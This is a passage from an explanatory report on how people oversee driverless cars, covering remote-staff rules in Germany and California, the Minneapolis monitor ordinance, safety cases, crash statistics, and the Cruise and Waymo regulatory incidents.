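On a normal day, the company would hardly notice the difference between 100 operators and 15. In a mass stoppage, the last taxi in the queue would wait more than half an hour longer with 15. A regulator who looked only at ordinary response times could conclude that one operator for 20 taxis was plenty. The San Francisco blackout is a reason to test mass stoppages too, although fewer operators would be needed if the cars could move out of the way by themselves.

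A fixed ratio of staff to cars is easy to inspect, but it requires the same staffing for cars that need help every ten minutes as for cars that need it twice a week. Germany's requirement that someone be able to respond at all times more directly addresses whether help is available when a car needs it, but is harder to check. An authority could combine the two by asking a company to show how long its cars would wait for help after a simulated network failure, and then setting a minimum number of staff for that fleet.

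Germany would need such a test more than most countries. Its law requires a vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition whenever the radio connection breaks, so a regional network failure could stop a whole fleet. A vehicle without conventional driving controls may leave that condition only when the supervisor initiates it. The supervisor would also have to investigate and document each stop, although vehicles endangering traffic can be removed before that is done. These precautions make sense for one faulty car, but they could delay clearing hundreds of working cars.

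### What does naming someone achieve?

In all four countries, the law can hold someone responsible without requiring them to judge each action. This works best when the person has time to carry out their duties. A German supervisor can decide whether a stopped taxi may cross a solid line, and a Japanese supervisor can send help after a crash. A British operator can lose its licence if its oversight is inadequate, so it has a reason to employ enough staff.

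None of this directly helps a pedestrian whom the car has failed to detect. The safety of anyone already in the car's path depends on how well the ADS drives. Afterwards, the responsible person or company can exercise system-level oversight by learning from the failure and keeping the vehicles off the road until someone has corrected it.

A named individual may also appear to have more control than they do. The German supervisor can deactivate the vehicle at any time, so an injured pedestrian might argue that the supervisor should have done so. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, supervisors are liable under general tort law if they negligently or deliberately breach their statutory duties, but unlike drivers, they are not presumed to be at fault. Since the Act doesn't require supervisors to watch the vehicle constantly, a claim against one who received no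 warning should usually fail.

The injured pedestrian would still have a claim against the vehicle's keeper, who is liable even without fault, and could recover directly from the keeper's insurer. The limit for injuries from automated driving is €10 million, twice the ordinary amount. The keeper is usually also liable if a supervisor is negligent. German law can therefore compensate the pedestrian without assuming that a supervisor in an operations centre could have braked in time.

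## What human involvement do US federal, state and city rules require?

The United States has no national equivalent of Germany's technical supervisor or Japan's operation supervisor. Federal law regulates how manufacturers design and build vehicles, including controls such as the brake pedal. States license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic law, so rules about who must be ready to brake usually come from them.

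States have to be careful when regulating vehicle equipment and design, which are the responsibility of NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Partly for this reason, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cut back the rule it wanted on the light inside the car that shows when the ADS is driving, keeping only what state law already required.

Cities usually have the least power. Texas bars its cities from regulating automated driving. In California, a company that wants to test driverless cars must tell the local authorities which roads it will use, when, and with how many vehicles, but the state issues the permit.

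### Federal rules for cars without pedals

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no authority approves a design before sale. Many of the standards assume a human driver. For example, the brake standard for light vehicles requires a foot control, which is useless in a car that nobody inside can drive.

NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), published on 31 July, describes how the agency is adapting its rules. Much of this work was still at the proposal stage.

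| Federal measure | Status in July 2026 | What it means for people |
|---|---|---|
| Brake standard | Proposed in June 2026 | Would separate the requirements for vehicles with and without manual controls |
| Standards on gear displays, wipers and defrosters | Proposed in March 2026 | Would exempt automated vehicles without manual controls |
| Performance standards for ADSs | NHTSA announced the start of work in March 2026 | No requirement yet |
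| New exemption process | In use since June 2025 | Lets NHTSA set conditions and change them later |
| Crash reporting order | In force, last amended in 2025 | Companies must report certain crashes |

None of these measures requires anyone to supervise a driverless car. NHTSA says its proposed changes would keep the safety performance that the current standards require. But the changes would make it easier to sell cars in which a person on board could do little more than request a stop.

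Until the standards change, a manufacturer needs an exemption to sell or commercially run a car that doesn't meet them. The usual limit is 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill of early 2026, proposed raising it to 90,000. NHTSA used to set conditions that stayed fixed for an exempted vehicle's whole life. It now subjects these vehicles to "continued operational oversight" and puts the details in a separate authorisation, which it can revise as the software improves or problems appear.

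Here NHTSA itself provides the oversight, at the system level. The law lets the agency set any terms it considers appropriate in an authorisation, so it could presumably require a minimum number of remote assistants or a maximum response time. The July notice doesn't propose this. Such a requirement would also not cover many robotaxis, since an ordinary car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals generally needs no exemption.

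The planned performance standards could apply to every new automated vehicle. By law, a federal standard must be objective and practicable, with tests that a manufacturer can run. NHTSA could test whether a car stops safely after losing its connection to remote staff, but it would struggle to write a test for whether the staff are paying enough attention.

Federal law sets no qualifications, response times or latency limits for the people who remotely assist driverless cars. Congress or NHTSA could change that, and Senator Markey announced plans for a bill after his inquiry into remote staff.

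### Who may assist or drive a car remotely in California?

California's rules go much further. The state adopted them on 28 April 2026, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the nation. The testing rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, distinguish three jobs.

| | Test driver | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
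|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Monitors the road and the ADS from the driver's seat, and takes over immediately if needed | Does part or all of the driving in real time from elsewhere | Gives the ADS information, advice or new goals, or alerts it that it needs to stop |
| Individual state permit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Held for at least three years | Held for at least three years, for the right type of vehicle | Valid licence |
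| Driving record | At most one violation point, no recent at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | Same | No requirement |
| Training | Company course, including defensive driving | Certification for each remote driving task | Certification for each type of request |

A late draft of the California DMV's deployment rules, *Second Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.8*, applies the same requirements for remote staff to cars in commercial service.

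An employee who steers a stuck Tesla at up to 16 km/h would clearly be a remote driver. Waymo's tool for prompting a car forward at 3 km/h is harder to classify. Anyone who does even "part" of the driving task in real time is a remote driver, which suggests that the person using the tool needs a permit. But California also requires every remote assistant to be able to make a car move as an emergency official directs, and its form for reporting stranded cars has a category for those that moved on an assistant's command. Telling a car to move therefore doesn't always count as driving it. The classification probably depends on whether the ADS still controls the movement and watches for obstacles.

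The California DMV's first draft required a permit for every remote assistant. The agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped this requirement because assistants don't drive, so it has less need to check their driving records, and because they change jobs often enough to make individual permits a burden. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, had supported permits for both groups and wanted remote staff to be available to police officers investigating a crash.

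I would not expect a permit based on driving records to improve assistants' answers much.

 

In the Austin school bus incident, someone misread a scene on a screen. A clean record is little evidence that a person can read such scenes correctly. Certification for each type of request tests that skill more directly, although companies design the tests themselves.

A company must describe how it will prevent fatigue among remote drivers, but the section on remote assistants has no such requirement, even though assistants at Aurora work 12-hour shifts. The DMV confirmed to the California State Assembly that a foreign driving licence is enough for either job, so Waymo can keep using assistants in the Philippines.

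### How many remote staff are enough?

California requires a company to describe how it assigns requests and how it calculates the number of assistants needed at a given time. The state does not set a minimum number.

An earlier draft of the rules would also have required companies running a commercial service to state how many people deal with cars that have reached a minimal risk condition, where those people are and how quickly they respond. The California DMV removed this requirement because of the "dynamic nature" of supporting vehicles in different operational design domains, and said it could still ask about particular incidents. That is a weak reason for dropping the figures altogether, because a company whose staffing varies could report a range, or the number of staff for every hundred cars in service. The figures would have been most useful before the San Francisco blackout.

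To run driverless vehicles in California, a company must give the DMV a safety case that covers response times for remote assistance, the average and maximum latency, and how the company tested that its operations can cope with these delays. Aurora and Tesla gave Senator Markey no latency figures, but they would have to give them to the DMV. Companies can ask to keep such details confidential, so the public may see only a redacted version.

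Companies must also continuously monitor each driverless test car and its communication link. The rule requires "a system and process" for this, which software could provide, so nobody has to watch the road. A remote assistant must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its path, but an assistant who isn't watching will do so only after being alerted.

### Thirty seconds to answer the phone

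Some of the new duties address problems firefighters and police have had with stopped robotaxis. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to provide a dedicated emergency line and answer it within 30 seconds. The person who answers must have situational awareness of the car. An official beside the car must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through the car's intercom.

The 30-second limit is a large improvement on the 53 minutes that one San Francisco dispatcher spent on the line during the blackout, but it applies only to answering the call. The company has no deadline for moving the car, so an ambulance can remain stuck behind it even after an employee answers.

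Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car or make it move as an official directs. If the car has an override system, they must also be able to let the official move it. The DMV limited the override duty after hearing concerns about vehicles built without manual controls. A firefighter who finds one of these vehicles blocking a station entrance may therefore depend on a remote person and a working connection to move it.

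Officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an emergency area. The company has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet. Cars already inside must leave, but that could take far longer than two minutes in gridlocked streets.

### A traffic notice with no fine

When a driverless car runs a red light, a police officer has no driver to ticket. Since July, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer instead. In a traffic stop, the officer can leave the notice in the car with its registration papers. The company has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent, so the DMV may depend on the company to report its own alleged offence. When officers see a violation without stopping the car, they must send the DMV a copy of the notice themselves.

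The notice has no set penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV will do with one, according to the California State Assembly's briefing. A human driver who gets enough tickets loses their licence, and the nearest equivalent for a robotaxi company is a restriction on its permit.

Until April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when cars from the robotaxi company Cruise caused a series of disruptions in August 2023, the agency had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It can now order a smaller fleet, a smaller operating area or shorter hours. It can also require "an autonomous vehicle test driver or support personnel" to be in the vehicle under certain conditions. If a hazard is imminent, a restriction can take effect immediately, and the company can have it lifted by showing it has fixed the problem.

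The choice between a test driver and support personnel matters because a test driver must monitor the car and be able to take control at once, while the testing rules don't define support personnel. They might only have to drive a stranded car out of the way, and might not have to watch the road until then. Support personnel like that would help if the cars were blocking junctions, but not if the ADS were failing to detect pedestrians. In that case, it would be safer to take the cars off the road than to rely on test drivers staying alert.

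California's DMV required the robotaxi company Pony.ai to put a safety driver back in the car when it reinstated the company's permit after a 2021 crash, according to the California State Assembly. A rounding error had shut down a test vehicle's automated driving system, and the vehicle hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds. The DMV also suspended Pony.ai for letting people with safety violations work as test drivers.

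### Why did California stop counting take-overs?

For years California was the main public source of figures on how often people took over from automated cars. Companies testing there reported these "disengagements" each year. The 2026 rules ended this reporting because the DMV concluded that it gave no meaningful insight into safety. The reports included take-overs that were routine or merely cautious.

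Suppose test drivers at one company take over 100 times in 100,000 miles, 95 times as a precaution and five times because the ADS has failed. At another company, they take over 20 times in the same distance, always because the ADS has failed. The second company's drivers take over after a failure four times as often, but the first company ranks worse on total takeovers because it has five times as many. Publishing such a ranking also gives companies a reason to discourage drivers from taking over when they are unsure.

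The developers wanted the change too. Kodiak, which makes automated lorries, told the DMV that disengagements were not a reliable indicator of safety, and the industry as a whole opposed plans to expand the reports. Four kinds of monthly report have replaced them, starting about four months after the rules took effect:

- **System failures.** A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the ADS from driving reliably.
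- **Immobilisations.** A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away.
- **Hard braking.** A test car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or more.
- **Miles driven.** Companies give separate totals for testing with and without a test driver.

A company must report every system failure, regardless of what its simulations predict would have happened without the take-over. This makes the reports harder to manipulate.

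Much depends, though, on what counts as a malfunction. In Tempe, Uber's software detected Elaine Herzberg but failed to predict her path. If a test driver had braked in time, Uber might have argued that nothing had malfunctioned, because the software had worked as designed. The old rules would have counted that take-over if safety required it. These take-overs are the most informative about human oversight, because they show a person catching a mistake that the ADS had not detected.

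Companies also don't have to report hard braking on streets with speed limits below 35 mph, even when a car meets the threshold by braking from 50 km/h at 7 m/s² to avoid a pedestrian. The DMV limited the requirement to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. It will therefore learn more about unnecessary braking on fast roads than about near misses with pedestrians on slow ones.

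The DMV could have kept the take-over reports and required companies to separate precautions from corrections and make recordings available for checking. This would have preserved a record of how often people overrode the system, but it would have cost more, and companies would still have made the first judgment about which take-overs were corrections.

### Should someone have to ride in the car?

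Some lawmakers want a person in every automated vehicle all the time, not only during tests or after a problem. In September 2026, members of the Minneapolis City Council proposed requiring a human monitor in the driver's seat of every driverless taxi. MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026) reports that the council members cited safety and the possible loss of work for Uber and Lyft drivers. Rogelberg's *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (2026) says the monitors would have earned at least a minimum wage.

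The council approved the ordinance on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. An attempt to override the veto failed on 15 October with seven of the nine votes needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Minneapolis therefore has no such requirement, though supporters have promised to try again. Waymo was already testing there with people behind the wheel and had not begun carrying customers. Neighbouring St. Paul has asked its planning commission to study possible rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection.

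Boston councillors proposed a similar requirement in 2025, but it doesn't appear to have become law. The debate has continued in neighbouring Cambridge, where several groups warned a committee about economic and safety risks in October 2026 (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*).

California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in automated vehicles weighing more than about 4.5 tonnes, such as lorries, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. At the time, the DMV banned automated vehicles that heavy from public roads. The April 2026 rules lifted that ban.

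Under the new rules, a company must test its lorries for 500,000 miles with a driver on board before it can test them without one. For cars, the minimum is 50,000 miles. The haulage company Knight-Swift told the DMV that 500,000 miles was too few to compare automated lorries with lorries driven by people. That is true for fatal crashes, which are far too rare to show up in 500,000 miles. The DMV replied that the figure is a minimum and that it also considers the safety case and other test data.

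### What would the person on board do?

Safety and employment lead to different jobs. A law that says only that someone must be in the vehicle leaves open which of these that person has:

| Job | What the person needs | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the ADS | Steering wheel, pedals, training, breaks and someone checking their attention | Catches some errors that the ADS doesn't detect |
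| Stop the car | A stop button and constant attention | Ends a ride that is going wrong, but may be too slow in an emergency |
| Help when the car is stuck | The ability to move the car, but no need to watch the road | Clears junctions, helps passengers and talks to firefighters |

The monitor's equipment can matter as much as the monitor. For example, if a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 25 metres ahead and the monitor takes one second to react, full braking with a pedal at 7 m/s² reduces the impact speed to 22 km/h. A button that only requests a gentle stop at 2 m/s² reduces it to 44 km/h.

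The best argument for a monitor who corrects the ADS comes from Waymo's early tests, in which operators appear to have prevented one collision or minor contact about every 210,000 miles. At an average of 20 mph, that is one per 10,500 hours of monitoring. If a monitor costs $20 an hour, preventing each one costs about $210,000, and Waymo expected that none would have caused severe injuries. Preventing a death could justify spending far more. But as the software improves, the monitor has fewer errors to catch and, if the vigilance research is right, becomes less likely to catch each one.

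The third job is easier to do well. A person on board could have driven a Waymo car out of a dark junction in San Francisco without waiting for a remote assistant. Knight-Swift wanted the DMV to ban driverless testing of lorries carrying refrigerated food or flatbed loads, because someone has to keep checking the temperature or the straps. The DMV banned some riskier cargo, such as bulk liquids and hazardous materials that require warning placards, but not these loads. Sensors might do some of this checking, and a crew in a nearby van could serve several stranded taxis.

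### Do monitors make robotaxis safer?

Tesla has run its robotaxis both with and without monitors, which should allow a direct comparison. When the service opened in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat, away from the pedals but able to stop the car. Tesla later put the monitor in the driver's seat for some trips, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides with no employee on board.

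But it doesn't appear to have published crash rates for the two arrangements, and it redacted the descriptions in its early federal crash reports. Even complete figures would be hard to interpret. A company removes monitors where it thinks the software is good enough, so the cars without monitors may drive on easier roads with newer software. Those cars could have fewer crashes even if monitors prevent many crashes.

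Nationally, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving ADSs between June and December 2025, and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance. These totals don't show which is safer either, because they don't account for miles driven.

California's new reports may help show whether test drivers reduce crashes, because they separate miles with a test driver from miles without one. In the year to November 2025, companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the state, nearly half of them driverless. Researchers could compare crashes per mile with and without a test driver, ideally for the same company, software and streets. A fairer test would assign test drivers at random to cars on the same routes, but serious crashes are so rare that the test might have to run for years.

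### Safety rule or jobs rule?

Frey called the Minneapolis ordinance a back-door ban on companies like Waymo, and Waymo's staffing figures support that description. The company has about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, so it would need more than 40 times as many people to put one in every car at once. It would then have to pay for both a worker and the automated driving technology in each taxi.

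That cost is part of the aim for someone trying to protect drivers' jobs. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, judged that jobs mattered more than safety in the proposal. Supporters spoke of thousands of rideshare jobs, and losing that income would be a serious harm even if the cars were perfectly safe.

The DMV gave a rather limited answer to a similar worry about lorry drivers. It expected little initial effect on jobs because few manufacturers are involved, and predicted new work operating and maintaining terminals. That may be right for the first year, but the answer doesn't cover how drivers' jobs might change over ten years.

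If a city requires a human monitor for safety, it should say what the monitor must do, check that they do it, and drop the requirement once good evidence shows that the cars are as safe without a monitor. If the purpose is employment, better software is no reason to drop the requirement, and the person doesn't need to spend the shift watching for a rare mistake. Helping passengers with luggage or wheelchairs would be more useful, and people can do it well for hours.

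## How can people oversee a driving system without reviewing its decisions?

In system-level oversight, people decide whether an automated driving system may use a road at all, and leave each manoeuvre to the system. They have months to decide and can change their decision later, whereas a monitor on board has a second or two to catch a mistake.

Suppose a road crew closes two lanes of a freeway, the American term for a motorway, to resurface them at night. A driverless taxi that misreads the cones could drive into the closed lanes, where people are working on foot, without ever asking remote staff for help. System-level oversight gives people several other chances to deal with the hazard:

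| Stage | What people do about closed lanes |
|---|---|
| Safety case | The manufacturer argues, with evidence, that its cars will stay out of them |
| Limits on where the car may drive | The manufacturer or an authority keeps the cars off some or all freeways |
| Recorded data | The manufacturer equips each car to store what it detected and did |
| In-service monitoring | The manufacturer looks for entries into closed lanes and reports serious ones |
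| Investigation | Engineers and officials find out why a car went in |
| Recall | The manufacturer corrects the software in every affected car |
| Restriction or withdrawal | An authority limits the permission to drive, or ends it |

Engineers have to find out what went wrong before they can correct the software, but an authority can bar automated cars from freeways in the meantime.

### What does a safety case claim?

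UN Regulation 185, due to take effect around 30 January 2027, would make much of this sequence legally required. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists a safety case, a safety management system, credible testing, in-service monitoring and a data recorder as requirements. The regulation will not apply to Waymo in California, but the state has its own safety case requirement.

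A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft global regulation that shares most of its content with Regulation 185, describes how a manufacturer uses it to show that it has identified the hazards, reduced them, and left no unreasonable risk. The part about closed lanes might look like this:

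| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS recognises a closed lane in time to stay out | Recordings of real closures, track tests, simulations | A crew sets out cones in a pattern that nobody tested |
| The ADS knows about planned closures | Comparisons of its map with actual roadworks | The crew starts early |
| A car that enters anyway notices and gets out without endangering workers | Track tests that begin inside a closure | The ADS takes the empty lane for an open one |
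| The company finds out about every entry | Staged entries, checks of recorded drives | The software that misread the closure also records the drive as normal |

The last two claims are there because the first two will sometimes fail.

A company's cars would have to handle about 3,000 varied closures without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. The company can't build that many on a test track, so it would have to simulate most of them, and the results would mean little unless the simulated closures resembled real ones. According to Sidley, the draft requires manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible, and lets authorities ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 may be too high, because a fleet that passed 200 closures a night would enter one about every five nights.

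Neither of those numbers comes from the UN rules. The draft global text says that the ADS's driving "shall not cause a collision", but sets no failure rate for closed lanes or anything else. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This lets an authority ask about hazards the drafters didn't foresee, but it also gives the manufacturer considerable freedom to choose the tests that others will use to judge it. In September the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provisions.

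The safety management system is meant to limit that freedom. It covers how the company works, from development to service, and independent auditors examine it periodically. An auditor could ask who at the company learns that a vehicle has entered a closed lane, how soon they learn it, and whether they can stop the service.

### Which roads may it use?

A manufacturer can also avoid a hazard by excluding it from the operational design domain, which the draft global rules require the manufacturer to describe.

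Roadworks are hard to handle under this scheme, because a freeway lane can be inside the domain at nine in the evening and outside it at ten. Either the ADS has to detect the change or somebody has to update it. Excluding every freeway is cruder but much easier to enforce, since anyone can see whether a driverless taxi is on one. However, the taxis then make the same journeys on city streets, where they meet more pedestrians and cyclists.

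### What should a company look for once the cars are in service?

Authorities approve a driving system based on predictions about how it will perform, and monitoring it in use tests those predictions. Under the draft described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers would have to report "critical and significant occurrences". The cars would also need a tamper-resistant recorder whose data an authority can retrieve in a standard format.

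Waiting for crashes would be a slow way to learn, so the European Commission proposed in October that safety indicators should include near misses and risky behaviour as well as crashes and injuries. It tested some of these indicators on American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an indicator based on the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

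Even a good indicator of close calls would raise many false alarms, because a fleet produces far more normal driving than crashes. It might flag 80% of dangerous moments and 20% of ordinary ones, which would give the company 200,000 false alarms in every million ordinary moments. It would also miss a taxi alone in a closed lane, which has plenty of room ahead until it reaches the workers. The company therefore has to look for broken rules as well as close calls.

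Much of this is not yet done in practice. In April, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". The article is about a European project that is building a system for this assessment, partly because periodic vehicle inspections can't assess complex driving software.

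### What can crash statistics prove?

The simplest check on a fleet is to compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Comparing deaths requires an enormous number of miles of driving.

US roads had about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, or one for every 91 million miles. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous as that, the chance of it driving a given distance without a death would be e^(−x), where x is the number of deaths to expect over that distance. When x is 3, the chance is just under 5%. A fleet with no deaths can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, to be no worse than human drivers after this many miles:

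3 ÷ (1.1 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 273 million miles

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock at the research organisation RAND did the same calculation with a slightly different death rate and got 275 million miles. Every death raises the distance:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to claim a death rate no worse than 1.1 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 270 million |
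| 1 | 430 million |
| 2 | 570 million |
| 5 | 960 million |

Waymo has now driven far enough for the first row. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June. But its cars have been in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car. The national figure counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include that crash.

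A fair comparison would need other adjustments too. The national rate includes country roads, which are deadlier per mile than the city streets where Waymo mostly drives, and this makes Waymo look safer by comparison. But the national rate counts a death once even if two cars were involved, while a company's total includes every fatal crash that any of its cars was in, and this makes Waymo look less safe. These errors are unlikely to cancel out exactly.

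Injury crashes are common enough to give a much firmer answer. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer of them than comparable human drivers. If those drivers had three injury crashes per million miles, they would have about 810 over 270 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have about 146. Random variation might add or remove about 24 crashes from Waymo's total, which would still leave a reduction of somewhere between 79% and 85%, too large for luck to explain.

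The comparison could still be biased. In a 2025 paper on Waymo's first 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared its crash rate with that of human drivers. They divided the number of crashes that Waymo has to report to NHTSA, regardless of fault, by those miles. They calculated the human rate from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same cities, adjusted for the streets where Waymo's cars drive most.

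People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward, using a federal estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If the latest analysis does the same, the reduction would still be about 74% without this correction, compared with 82% with it.

Which human drivers Waymo is compared with matters more. The comparison group includes drunk drivers and people driving old cars without automatic emergency braking. Beating that group is worthwhile because those are the drivers on the road, but the 82% figure doesn't measure how Waymo compares with a sober person in a new car, or with the UN's "competent and careful human driver".

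Critics have also objected that Waymo is assessing its own safety, and the safety expert Philip Koopman has long argued that injury figures can't show whether its cars reduce deaths. Outsiders can check Waymo's published crash data against federal reports, but they have to trust its mileage figures. A separate 2024 study with the insurer Swiss Re measured insurance claims and also favoured Waymo, finding 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles, although Waymo staff took part in that study too.

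Even a perfect comparison would miss two kinds of problems. The 270 million miles come from several years of software, and a new update could introduce a new fault. Errors that haven't hurt anyone yet also don't appear in crash statistics. Waymo's cars were driving into closed freeway lanes the same year the company published these results.

### What Cruise showed the regulator

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then started again and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), according to the California State Assembly.

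Cruise explained the second movement in its recall notice. After some collisions, the software pulled the car out of traffic when the car should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is usually a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but in this case the ADS had misclassified the collision and had not detected that someone was underneath the car.

California's DMV met with Cruise the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, that Cruise did not mention the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

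Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play it in full to regulators, but that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The employees didn't describe the dragging aloud. Even if the law firm's account is right, a state agency's understanding of a serious crash depended on whether the video played properly during a video call.

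The company agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and later paid $500,000 after admitting in a criminal case that it had filed a false one. It never regained its permit to drive without a person on board in California, and General Motors, its owner, closed the robotaxi business. Other companies now have a strong reason to be frank. But the fines came about a year after the crash, too late to help the DMV decide whether the company's other cars were safe.

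The kind of recorder the UN rules require could have shortened the first part of this. Even without video, officials would have known what to ask if they had seen a log showing that the car moved again after the impact. They would still have needed the right to read the log without waiting for the company.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

On 18 May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on Bay Area freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that had passed signs saying the ramp was closed. On 18 June, Miller (2026) reported more than a dozen incidents in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. By then, Waymo had paused freeway rides and issued a recall to update the cars' software. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo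 recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones*.

After freeway rides resumed, there was another incursion in November, when three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car appeared to try to get around a "traffic break", in which a highway patrol car holds back the vehicles behind it. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV blamed "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment present, and noted that they followed earlier restrictions and corrections.

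The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The order applies to both its commercial permit and its permit for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), and will remain in force until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. The DMV's April rules allowed it to ban freeway driving while letting the city service continue.

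By 17 November Waymo had also stopped using freeways in other states, which California couldn't have ordered. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas that had offered freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was the second such halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

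Two recalls followed on 19 November, one over how Waymo's vehicles handle closed freeway lanes and one over how they handle junctions where a person directs traffic. The recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, and that an update for the junction problem had reportedly already gone out.

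The closed-lane problem has no final fix yet. In *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, Hale (2026) counted 11 entries in the new filing and reported on 28 November that the cars were staying off freeways in the meantime. They still carry passengers on city streets.

The November entries prove that the June correction was incomplete, but we can't tell whether it helped, because the public reports don't include the number of closures the cars passed correctly. If the cars had passed 100 closures before the update and 10,000 after it, 11 further entries would be a large improvement.

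### How long did each problem last?

The speed of system-level oversight depends on where we start the clock.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise crash | DMV receives the full video | 11 days |
| Cruise crash | DMV suspends the permits | 22 days |
| Cruise crash | Cruise files a recall | 36 days |
| Waymo's May incidents | News of the first freeway recall | 31 days |
| Waymo's May incidents | California bars it from freeways | 177 days |
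| Waymo's November incidents | California bars it from freeways | A few days at most |
| Waymo's May incidents | Still no final fix on 28 November | 194 days |

The DMV acted quickly in November, but everyone involved had known about the hazard for almost six months. It took people about 177 days to find out that the first correction hadn't worked. Workers were at risk for less time than that, because the cars were off the freeways for part of the period.

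All of these times are far longer than a driving decision takes. A fleet giving 400,000 rides a week, as Waymo was in February, would complete about 1.3 million in the 22 days it took to suspend Cruise.

### Does this kind of oversight come too late?

Oversight of this kind often begins after someone has been hurt. The DMV looked at Cruise's software only after the pedestrian in San Francisco had been injured. Human drivers are treated in much the same way, since they usually lose their licences after doing something dangerous. A company can act earlier, on a warning that involved no injuries. California barred Waymo from freeways without waiting for a car to hit a road worker. However, it was partly luck that nobody was hurt in the first 11 incidents listed in the November filing, so an authority that relies on early warnings has to treat a harmless incident as seriously as a crash.

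Rare failures are harder to find in testing. If a fault causes trouble once every 10 million miles, the chance of seeing it in the 50,000 miles of testing that California requires is about 0.5%. A fleet that drives 270 million miles should encounter it about 27 times, which would reveal the fault, but on public roads with passengers on board. Track tests and simulations can reproduce some rare events sooner, if someone thinks of them. A UN task force set up in September will work on exchanging information about driving scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This could let every company test for a road closure that only one company's system had mishandled.

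People can find a fault in a driving system without being able to explain it. Japan has warned that crashes involving end-to-end systems may be hard to reproduce or trace to a cause. An authority can still restrict such a system, but it would have more trouble judging whether a correction had removed the fault or only caused it to appear in other situations.

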